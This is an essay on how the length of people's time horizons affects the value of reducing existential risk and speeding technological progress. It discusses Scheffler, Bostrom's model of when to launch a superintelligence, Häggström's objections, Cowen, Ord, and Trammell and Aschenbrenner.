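The estimates so far count only early deaths. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler thinks that people now alive have another stake in humanity's survival. In his thought experiment, a person knows that an asteroid will strike after she has died in old age. It won't shorten her life, but he expects that she would still see less point in much of what she does. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists activities that he thinks would suffer, including scientific research, political activism, building institutions and having children. Art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex might suffer too.

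Some of this is ordinary instrumental reasoning. A cancer researcher needs future patients, as the library's founder needs future readers. But suppose a historian only wants to understand the fall of Rome and will finish her work a year before she dies. The asteroid can't stop her, so achieving her goal doesn't depend on humanity's survival. Scheffler suggests that she might lose interest in it anyway. His thesis, quoted in Pomona College's course notes, is that much of what we care about would stop mattering to us if we lost confidence in humanity's survival.

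In Scheffler's second case, everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early, and the species ends with the last person now alive. A calculation that counts only lives cut short would therefore put the loss at zero. But if Scheffler is right, the people living through it would lose much of what makes their lives worthwhile, and even a strict person-affecting view should count that loss.

The loss comes from what people expect, though. If nobody knew about the asteroid, nobody would lose heart, and a comforting lie would protect the historian's enthusiasm as well as a working defence system would. So an agent who cares only about how her own life goes has a reason to stay confident about the future, but that isn't a reason to make it safe. If the historian would mind the asteroid even if she never learned of it, then she cares about something that happens after her death, and her horizon is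 longer than it seemed. The thought experiment is better evidence that few people have short horizons than that those who do should protect civilisation.

Reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston raised the serious objection that this view makes life resemble a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when it runs out of recruits. If each generation's projects have a point only because another generation will follow, the last generation's projects have none. The generation before it was then relying on something worthless, and so on back to the present. Since humanity will certainly end some day, everyone's projects should already be pointless, which is hard to believe.

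The natural reply is that the dependence is partial and weakens the further off extinction is. Most people have heard that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, yet they go on writing books and raising children. They seem to need humanity to outlast them by perhaps a few centuries. If so, Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to want humanity to survive those centuries, but little reason to care about the million years after that.

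### Large disasters or extinction?

A short horizon also changes which disasters matter most. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, by Alexandrie and Eden, discusses his argument that the deaths of the last 1 per cent matter most because extinction prevents every later generation from existing. For someone who counts only people now alive, the ranking reverses. The first 99 per cent are nearly eight billion people and the last 1 per cent are 80 million, so preventing the first war matters 99 times as much as keeping it from killing everyone.

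An agent with a short horizon should care much more about nuclear war, relative to AI and engineered pandemics, than a longtermist does. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 per cent. If a full-scale war would kill five billion people, nearly all the expected deaths come from wars that humanity would survive. The agent should also value vaccines and early detection for their help against ordinary epidemics, which are far more likely than extinction.

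Refuges, by contrast, are hard to justify if only the next few decades count. A bunker that let 10,000 people outlive a disaster and start again would save at most 10,000 lives, and a vaccination campaign could do that for much less money. A longtermist might think the bunker worth almost any price, because those 10,000 people could have descendants for millions of years.

Shulman and Thornley accept that a government with a strong longtermist policy would build refuges, spend more on prevention and move some money away from nuclear risks. It might also pay scientists to stay out of dangerous fields, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. Voters would not accept such a policy. But they argue that the ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it already funds the most effective measures, and each measure leaves less risk for the next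 to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous outbreak and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak would destroy civilisation, which makes a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but by only a quarter of a point if early detection had already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation.

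Shulman and Thornley do not quantify "almost as much", and the gap may seem small to a voter but enormous to a longtermist. If the future would hold 100 trillion people on average, as in the asteroid example that Greaves and colleagues discuss, an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 100 million fewer lives in expectation.

To narrow the gap, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments count what citizens are willing to pay for future generations. Five dollars a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. They also cite a survey in which only 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that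 future life would be much better than life today.

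## Would the prospect of a very long life make people more careful with civilisation?

A person who cares only about her own lifetime has more to lose from a catastrophe if that lifetime will be long. If she expected to live for a thousand years, she might guard civilisation as carefully as someone who cares about distant generations. But nobody can live that long yet, and if a dangerous new technology is the only way to do so, she may want it sooner than is safe.

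Bostrom described both effects in 2003, in a paper mainly about the value lost by delaying space settlement. On a person-affecting view, he argued, each person alive at the time of a sudden extinction would lose about 40 years of life. He considered this loss roughly comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make existential risk very important but not overriding. The loss would be greater if some people now alive might live to enjoy the resources of other star systems. Because technological forecasts have a poor record, he thought nobody should put the chance of this below about 1 per cent.

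The effect of a 1 per cent chance of a longer life depends on how long that life would be. A 1 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years raises the average loss from extinction from 40 years to about 54, while a 1 per cent chance of a billion years raises it to about ten million. Bostrom was considering the second kind of life, in which minds would be greatly expanded as well as preserved. He conceded that vast resources might add little to a person's welfare, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. But he saw no clear reason why extra years of healthy life should lose their value in the same way.

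The prospect of a very long life also gives people a reason to hurry. Someone who counts possible future people can accept a long delay for a little more safety, because whoever is alive later will enjoy the benefits. On a person-affecting view, people who die during the delay lose their chance, and benefits to people born later don't make up for that. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting altruist has to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe killing them all.

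### How much risk is a long life worth?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts numbers on that balance for one technology, an AI far more capable than people. He thinks it could cure every disease and reverse ageing, but might also kill everyone. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. He considers only people who already exist, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

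Suppose that people face a constant yearly chance of death, *m*₀. Their average remaining life is then 1/*m*₀, so a chance of 2.5 per cent a year gives 40 years. If the launch of a superintelligence succeeds, the yearly chance falls to *m*₁. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once, with a risk *x* that everyone dies, gives people more good life on average than never launching if

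(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀,

which is the same as

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If medicine kept everyone at that level, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If quality of life did not improve, the highest acceptable risk would then be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people would give up. If ageing turned out to be untreatable and people gained only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Doubling the quality of life would raise these two figures to 99 and 67 per cent.

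These thresholds count a year in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 40 years of life expectancy are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the 97 per cent threshold falls to 44 per cent. Bostrom does not give this figure, which comes from adding 3 per cent to both mortality rates in the formula. But it fits his finding that, at the same discount rate and if the technology never becomes safer, people should launch at a risk of 20 per cent and never at 50 per cent.

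An impatient agent therefore has less reason to gamble with civilisation for the sake of a very long life.

Under the formula, the choice also depends on age. At 3 per cent, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 76 per cent, while someone with 70 years left should accept no more than 31 per cent. These figures again treat each person's yearly chance of death as constant. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have the most to gain from an early launch. Some old people may still want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out.

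Many people would reject the 97 per cent gamble because they value the fortieth extra year much more than the thousandth. Bostrom observes that few would toss a coin if heads doubled the rest of their lives and tails killed them at once. He therefore uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74. Someone who valued life this way would refuse the coin toss but would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double the rest of her life. The undiscounted threshold for a 1,400-year life falls only from 97 to 93 per cent. If 93 per cent still seems far too bold, most people must value extra years much less than these estimates suggest, or dislike this kind of risk for some other reason.

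Some people might think that a life is complete after about seventy years and that further years add little. The hope of living to 1,400 would then justify much less risk, but it would also add little to what people would lose through extinction. Bostrom replies that old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness, so people's lack of enthusiasm for it is weak evidence of how they would value extra years in good health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients wanted to keep living even in poor health, but their choice involved only months, so it doesn't show how much they would value extra centuries.

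Longer lives also raise the tolerable risk in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones. In Bostrom's summary, a planner maximising total welfare chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers mortality, the planner should tolerate a much greater total risk.

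The difference makes sense because extra wealth is worth little to someone who is already rich, whereas lower mortality gives people more years of life, which are what extinction would take away. By Bostrom's formula, an AI that only halved mortality would be worth a 50 per cent risk of everyone dying.

### Waiting for better odds

People could spend years making the technology safer before launching it, although some of them would die in the meantime. A heart patient might similarly put off an operation until a better surgeon is available.

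Bostrom supposes that safety research lowers the risk by the same fraction every year. Waiting is worthwhile while the fall in risk saves more life than the delay costs. Without discounting, the right moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which the risk is falling. That is about 69 per cent if research removes a hundredth of the risk each year, 19 per cent if it removes a tenth, and 3 per cent if it removes half. The table gives some of his waiting times, with no gain in the quality of life.

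| Fall in the risk each year | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

When research is very slow, waiting hardly helps, so it is better to launch while more people are still alive to benefit. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

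A better life after the launch is a reason to wait less, but only up to a point, because it also makes it more important to improve the odds of getting that life. Even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34 per cent, assuming a 3 per cent discount rate and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year.

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant mortality of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right life expectancy, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. If a risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the same formula gives a wait of about eleven years with mortality at 0.8 per cent, instead of eight months. The true wait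 would be somewhat shorter, because mortality rises as people now alive get older, but it would still be years.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the technology exists, when researchers can test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the technology quickly and then pause before using it widely. In one of his scenarios, the risk that everyone dies falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, after which the risk would still be about 26 per cent.

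He also says a pause could backfire by coming too early to be useful, moving the work to less careful countries, or turning into a permanent ban. These risks are reasons to doubt that a real pause would work as well as the one in the model. They apply most strongly to a long pause that governments impose, and least to a pause in which a leading company uses up part of its own head start.

### A life hoped for and a life already secured

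The people in these calculations gamble because they do not yet have a long life. If ordinary medicine had already given everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and the new technology offered neither a longer nor a better life, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁, *q*₀ would equal *q*₁, and the highest acceptable risk would be zero.

People with such lives would also have much more reason to prevent other catastrophes. Suppose that civilisation faces a 17 per cent risk per century, the figure that follows from Ord's estimates, and that the disaster would kill everyone. Removing this risk would add about three years to the life expectancy of people who would otherwise have 40 years left. It would add about a thousand years for people who would otherwise have 1,400, because catastrophe would be a more likely cause of death for them than everything else combined. Most of this difference disappears if people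 are impatient. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, removing the risk is worth about 0.6 years to the first group and 1.9 years to the second.

People whose long lives are already secure have reason to be careful only if no much better life is on offer. In the formula, a life twice as good justifies a 50 per cent risk even if mortality cannot fall any further, and a life ten times as good justifies a 90 per cent risk. Without discounting, living 14,000 years instead of 1,400 also justifies a 90 per cent risk. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it justifies only about a 2 per cent risk, because nearly all the extra years are far away. Discounting does not change the risk that a better life justifies, because the improvement begins at once.

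Bostrom works out what happens if mortality falls to the 1,400-year level as soon as the technology exists but before anyone launches it. The table uses the scenario above with the fastest early progress and assumes that life is twice as good after the launch. The percentages in brackets are the risk remaining at the launch, calculated from his rates of progress.

| Risk at the start of the pause | Ordinary mortality, 3% discounting | Low mortality, 3% discounting | Low mortality, 1.5% discounting |
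|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years (10%) | 1.3 years (10%) | 5.1 years (9%) |
| 50% | 1.3 years (26%) | 6.3 years (20%) | 14.9 years (17%) |
| 80% | 6.3 years (32%) | 18 years (26%) | 33.8 years (19%) |

Long-lived people wait longer, especially if they are patient and the risk is high, but they do not become very careful. Even the most patient of them, who could expect to live for another 1,400 years without the technology, would accept a 17 per cent chance of universal death for a life twice as good. This is partly because safety research in this scenario eventually becomes very slow, so waiting longer would reduce the risk only slightly, and partly because they want the better life sooner. Somebody with no pure time preference and a secure 1,400 years could reasonably wait much longer.

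The result depends on what "twice as good" means here, which is hard to know. A person in constant pain can easily imagine a life twice as good as hers. A healthy woman who loves her work and friends might doubt that any life could be so much better than hers that it would justify risking everyone's death. If she thinks the gain would be 10 per cent, the highest risk she could accept under the formula is about 9 per cent, or less if she can wait.

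People can become more careful once they expect a long life, even before they have one. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years, without help from superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch of superintelligence would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years would now.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and readers criticised him for this on LessWrong, where he also posted the paper. Even a 10 per cent chance of reaching 1,400 years through ordinary medicine would raise people's life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to 176 and lower the threshold from 97 to 87 per cent. An even chance would lower it to 49 per cent. Bostrom told his readers that progress against ageing would lengthen the best delay for existing people, as would progress in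 cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later), but that technical progress on ageing has so far been slow.

So the 97 per cent figure applies to people who have short lives and see only one way to live much longer. The prospect of a very long life gives them a reason to hurry, but each additional way to get one makes them more careful with civilisation.

### Objections to the gamble

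The most obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. He accepts that Bostrom is open about the restriction, but thinks it works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as a mere calculation, while policymakers may still act on it.

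Häggström also objects that the paper measures people's welfare and ignores most of what they want. He guesses that an average person would think it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and he does not favour paternalism that carries a large chance of killing everyone. He thinks that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

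Bostrom answered similar criticism from readers on LessWrong. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that working out the consequences of a theory is normal practice in philosophy, and argued that governments come closer to benefiting existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

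That reply is right, and a small concern for future people can change the result a great deal. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, the best time to launch in the simple timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. Another commenter suggested testing the case where people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the model, they could then wait about 22 years, which would reduce the risk to 16 per cent and still leave them a life expectancy of nearly 700 years.

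Nearly everyone who cares about future people also has a reason to want a lower risk. Concern for relatives may cancel out, because a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandson's sake while he wants an earlier one for hers. People who do not yet exist have no grandparents for whose sake they would want an earlier launch.

The commenter also pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone dies. Under the simple formula, killing 97 per cent of people now would then be justified if it let the remaining 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the original gamble seems worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, whereas the survivors of the killing could rebuild.

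Bostrom replied that the simple formula shows only when life expectancy would rise, not when a risk is acceptable, and that his later models add some of the factors it leaves out. He also gave two reasons why the cases may differ morally. Actively killing people may be worse than letting a technology develop, even if the same number die on average. Choosing victims at random also gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

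The point about equality, which the commenter admitted overlooking, is a good one. It explains part of the horror at killing 97 per cent of people, but it gives the original gamble little support. If everyone dies, nobody is worse off than anybody else, but few people would count that in the gamble's favour. The distinction between killing people and letting technology develop is also weaker here than in most cases, because a company that launches a system knowing it has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting something happen. Bostrom's first reply is correct about the 97 per cent, but his later models still sometimes favour a launch at a risk of 20 per cent or more.

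Some readers doubted that death is the worst thing that could happen. A few powerful people might use the technology to enslave everyone else, and the medicine could lengthen wretched lives as well as good ones. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful one would be good, the undiscounted threshold would fall from 97 per cent to 49. The formula also assumes that everyone would receive the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, the average gain would justify a risk of up to 77 per cent, but the other nine-tenths would have no selfish reason to accept any risk.

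### Do people with more time ahead plan further ahead?

These calculations describe what people would have reason to do, but people who lived for centuries might still think mainly about next week. Matthew Barnett, who has written about how anti-ageing research could affect the long-term future, considers the possibility that longer lives would lead people to care more about that future. Nobody can test this on people who expect to live for centuries, but there is some evidence about smaller changes in how much time people expect to have left.

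Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease. A child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the mutation. They compared people who began with the same risk but later learned, from a genetic test or early symptoms, whether they carried it. Those who learned they had less time completed less education and job training. They estimated that a 10 per cent longer life expectancy makes people about 4 per cent more likely to finish college. On this estimate, differences in life expectancy explain about a tenth of the differences in college enrolment between countries.

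The design is strong because people inherit the mutation by chance. However, the disease also affects the mind, so early symptoms might interfere with education directly. The result can't be extrapolated to very long lives. Doing so would imply that a life 35 times as long makes people four times as likely to finish college, which is impossible wherever more than a quarter already do.

Russett and Slemrod (1993), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, looked at the danger to civilisation instead of the length of individual lives. Using survey data from individuals at the end of the Cold War, they found that reduced fear of nuclear war was linked to higher saving, as one would expect if people save less when they doubt they will live to spend the money. But such a survey cannot easily rule out other explanations. Cheerful people, for example, may both worry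 less about war and feel more confident about their finances.

These findings suggest that people invest more in the future when they expect to see more of it. But both studies measure private investment, where the person who pays also gets most of the benefit. A woman who finishes college earns a higher salary, and a man who saves can spend the money later. Neither study measures whether people vote for arms control, give money to prevent pandemics or do anything else to protect civilisation. Russett and Slemrod's result also suggests that a safer world makes people plan ahead, whereas the question here is whether people who plan ahead make the world safer.

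A long life would also do little to make selfish people pay for safety on their own. A woman who alone paid her share of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would get about a thousandth of a cent's worth of safety. If her life were 35 times as long, and each year were worth as much to her, she would get about a thirtieth of a cent's worth.

Much longer lives could also make civilisation less safe. Today even the most secure dictator dies eventually, and his death gives others a chance to change the regime. A dictator who did not age could stay in power for centuries, which would make permanent totalitarianism more likely. Scientists, judges and business leaders might also keep their positions for much longer, so mistaken ideas might take longer to disappear. On the other hand, an official who expected to be alive in 300 years could not leave long-term problems to later generations.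 Which effect would be larger probably depends on how societies divide power, and term limits would matter much more than they do now.

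## Does a long time horizon call for technological progress as well as survival?

People who hope to live long enough to benefit from a technology have a reason to speed up its development. A perfectly patient agent can wait, so she would want progress only if she needed it to achieve her goals or if it made civilisation safer.

### Goals that need something new

Some long-term goals, such as the founder's, need civilisation only to carry on as it is. Providing clean water and a good school for every child needs money more than knowledge, since engineers and teachers already know how to do both. But curing every cancer needs new knowledge, and building a town on a planet orbiting another star needs technology that doesn't exist.

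With a long enough horizon, even the library needs new technology. According to Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so a library meant to last two billion would have to leave the planet. Natural disasters could matter sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At that upper limit, the chance is about 0.1 per cent over the founder's thousand years but 68 per cent over a million, so an agent who cares about the next million years has a much stronger reason to want better defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes.

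A goal can require technological progress without requiring it soon. If a woman only wants every cancer to be curable by the year 3000, a cure in 2900 suits her as well as one in 2100. If she also cares about the patients who would die in between, she has a reason to avoid every year of delay.

### Is permanent stagnation a catastrophe?

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential, even if nobody dies. If technology stopped improving today and ten billion people lived in each century until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years, there would be about 10^17 people in total. Bostrom estimates that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10^23 people at any one time. By that estimate, permanent stagnation would lose nearly all of humanity's potential. A thousand-year standstill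 would not be an existential catastrophe, because it would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future.

Many people would not call a billion peaceful years a catastrophe. The founder would be delighted with them. Someone with a person-affecting view may see no victim, since the people who would have lived around other stars will never exist. Someone who cares about how well people live, rather than how many there are, may think Earth is enough. Ord describes a possible future in which people live modestly and in harmony with nature for a million years, and some people would choose that over settling the galaxy. A pessimist who expects settlers to spread suffering would choose it too.

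These people disagree with Bostrom about what is valuable, but they also have to assume that a stagnant society could last, which is doubtful if it keeps its nuclear weapons.

### The price of a second's delay

On an impersonal view, every day that space remains unsettled adds to a loss of possible lives. Bostrom estimates this loss in a 2003 paper on delayed space settlement. He counts about 10^13 stars in our supercluster and supposes that each could support 10^10 people. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10^23 lives, or more than ten trillion a second. The loss is larger if computers could run human minds. Bostrom cites an estimate that a computer built around a single star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and a brain needs perhaps 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

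It would seem to follow that bringing space settlement forward by one second does more good than almost any charity. Bostrom draws a different conclusion, because a delay loses only the years of the delay, while an existential catastrophe loses all of them. Suppose that the future would last *T* years, all equally valuable. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × *T* years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if *T* is one billion, the percentage point is worth

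0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years of delay.

By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should put safety far ahead of speed.

He assumes that a later life counts as much as an earlier one. He allows that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting, but even a little discounting greatly shortens the delay that an agent should accept for safety. Suppose that a delay of *D* years would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent. An agent with pure time preference *r* should accept it if e^(−*rD*) is greater than 50/51, that is, if *D* is less than about 0.02/*r*.

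| Pure time preference per year | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 3% | 8 months |
| 1% | 2 years |
| 0.1% | 20 years |
| 0.0001% | 20,000 years |
| None, with a billion years at stake | 20 million years |

The last figure is double Bostrom's because civilisation has only about an even chance of surviving here, and a delay makes no difference if it doesn't survive. An agent who discounts at 3 per cent a year may still put safety first, but only if she can get it quickly.

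### Cowen's case for growth

Bostrom measures progress by the number of lives it makes possible. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues for growth because a much richer society can have more of nearly everything people care about, including health, art, leisure, knowledge and the relief of poverty. His argument does not require people to agree on what is valuable or to settle other stars. He concludes that someone who holds many values and discounts the future little should want the highest rate of growth that can last. He counts leisure and a clean environment as part of wealth, and he rejects violating basic human rights for the sake of growth.

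Much of the argument depends on compounding. If world income per person starts at $12,000 and grows by 1 per cent a year, it reaches about $32,000 in a century. At 2 per cent it reaches about $87,000, 2.7 times as much. After three centuries the faster economy is 19 times as rich as the slower one. An agent who discounts at 3 per cent gives the gap a century from now only about a twentieth of its full weight, so she would sacrifice little today to bring it about, and much less than a patient agent would.

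Growth seems to help most values, though it does not help all of them. It might make Welsh less likely to survive, for example, if richer people travel more and marry outside the valley.

Cowen has said in interviews that he expects civilisation to last for centuries, not millions of years. This strengthens the case for growth relative to safety. If everything will end in about 500 years whatever anyone does, raising the chance of surviving until then by one percentage point adds only about five years in expectation. Growth that makes the whole 500 years richer could easily be worth more.

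If civilisation lasts much longer, growth will presumably reach a ceiling. A society that grows at 2 per cent for a century gets as far as it would in 199 years at 1 per cent. If it then grows at 1 per cent, it reaches the ceiling 99 years sooner than if it had grown at 1 per cent throughout. The lasting effect of the faster century is therefore to make things happen sooner, and whether that has any value to a patient agent depends on how the future ends.

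### Bringing everything forward, including the end

Ord represents humanity's future as a curve showing the value of each year, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. He then asks what happens if all progress happens a year earlier, which moves the curve one year to the left.

Suppose that this year is worth 1 and that humanity's last year will be worth 50. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because the Sun burns out, then advancing progress by a year drops one year at today's level and adds one at the final level. In general,

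gain = (value of the last year − value of this year) × (years advanced),

which here is 49. But suppose that progress itself brings about the end, as it would if people were bound to discover a weapon that kills everyone. That discovery then comes a year sooner too. Humanity skips a year worth 1 and gets nothing in return, so the gain is −1. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album whose songs keep getting better. The listener reaches the best ones sooner but hears one song fewer.

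Ord distinguishes ends to humanity that progress would not bring forward, such as those caused by the Sun, asteroids or supervolcanoes, from ends that it might bring forward, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy. He does not say which kind is more likely. He complains that historians and economists who praise progress rarely ask whether it will also shorten humanity's future, which a detailed record of how it has improved people's lives cannot show.

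Even with a fixed end date, a longer future does not make advancing progress more valuable. The gain in the example is 49 whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. The value of reducing extinction risk does grow with the length of the future. If the average year of a million-year future is worth 50, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth 50, slightly more than the 49 gained by bringing all progress forward by a year. Ord thinks a one-year advance might take as much work as everyone alive could do in a year.

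A permanent acceleration could be worth more, because its lead over the original path keeps growing. Ord doubts that many people have the chance to cause one. Farming sped up history, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers may only have made the acceleration happen earlier.

Someone who wants faster progress could appeal to pure time preference, since an impatient agent gains by getting good things early even if there are fewer of them overall. Ord's essay for Forethought calls this robbing tomorrow to pay for today, and a patient agent cannot use the argument. She could instead argue that progress is better than stasis. Ord does not address that claim, because he compares only two paths, both of which include progress. A society whose value never rises above 1 a year is much worse than one that climbs to 50 a year and then ends, unless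 the static society lasts far longer.

### Can speed shorten the danger?

Bringing progress forward by a year might also skip a year of danger. Ord mentions that this could make an advance worthwhile even if progress brings the end closer. With a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the reduced risk would outweigh the lost year if the rest of the future were worth more than a thousand years like this one.

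Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out when faster technological progress makes civilisation safer. They distinguish "state risk", which depends on what technology exists, from "transition risk", which comes from developing more. Nuclear arsenals create state risk, because every year with them brings some chance of war. If all risk were state risk, civilisation would be like a driver crossing a valley prone to avalanches. She is safer if she crosses quickly, and if she stops, an avalanche will eventually reach her. Suppose civilisation faces a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year for fifty years and is safe after that. Its chance of getting through is 78 per cent. If it moves twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 88 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The danger might be lower at first, but people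 would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

If technological progress never makes civilisation safe, a catastrophe is certain however fast progress goes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that faster progress cannot make a catastrophe more likely in that case. But they show that in one version of their model it can make the catastrophe happen sooner, so an agent who wants as many good years as possible could still be worse off.

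They expect the danger to fall eventually because safety is a luxury that richer societies spend more on, which is also the reason behind Aschenbrenner's case for a time of perils. In their model, a planner at first spends nothing on safety, and the danger rises with technology. Later the planner spends a growing share of income on safety, and the danger falls. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have used it to describe pollution, which tends to rise as poor countries industrialise and fall once they can afford to clean up.

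The danger falls fast enough to leave some chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ever only if *η* is above 1. This parameter measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a standard estimate, at which doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of her next pound by about two-thirds. They also assume that, as technology advances, society can lower the danger without consuming less. The planner must spend sensibly on safety but need not care much about distant generations.

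In their simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent today and peaks about 25 years from now, and civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A ten-year leap in the world's technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a large benefit to a patient agent, but such a leap would be very hard to achieve if a single year's advance takes all of humanity a year. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package of safety measures would provide most of that benefit if it cut the risk by 0.5 points, as they hope, and about a seventh of the benefit on their cautious estimate. So even if faster growth does make civilisation safer, paying for safety directly looks much cheaper. Growth has other benefits, and the simulation's result is mainly a reason not to slow all technology down to make the world safer.

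### The danger of new inventions

Halting technological progress would be wise if all the danger came from technologies not yet invented. But the 0.1 per cent hazard in the simulation is at least 870 times the natural risk, and nearly all of the difference comes from things people have already invented. More dangerous inventions may follow. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that faster growth only means drawing the same balls sooner. The total risk stays the same, but people have less time to prepare.

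Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that speed makes no difference to the total risk if each invention carries a fixed risk regardless of pace, and that stopping altogether would avoid the risks of later inventions. If nobody responds to the danger, faster progress raises the total risk when doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly danger, as might happen if hurried laboratories took less care. Under the best possible policy, faster progress raises the total risk only if the yearly danger grows even more steeply with pace. But they admit that their model understates the cost of safety here, because it lets one safety measure protect against every experiment at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases does work that way, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

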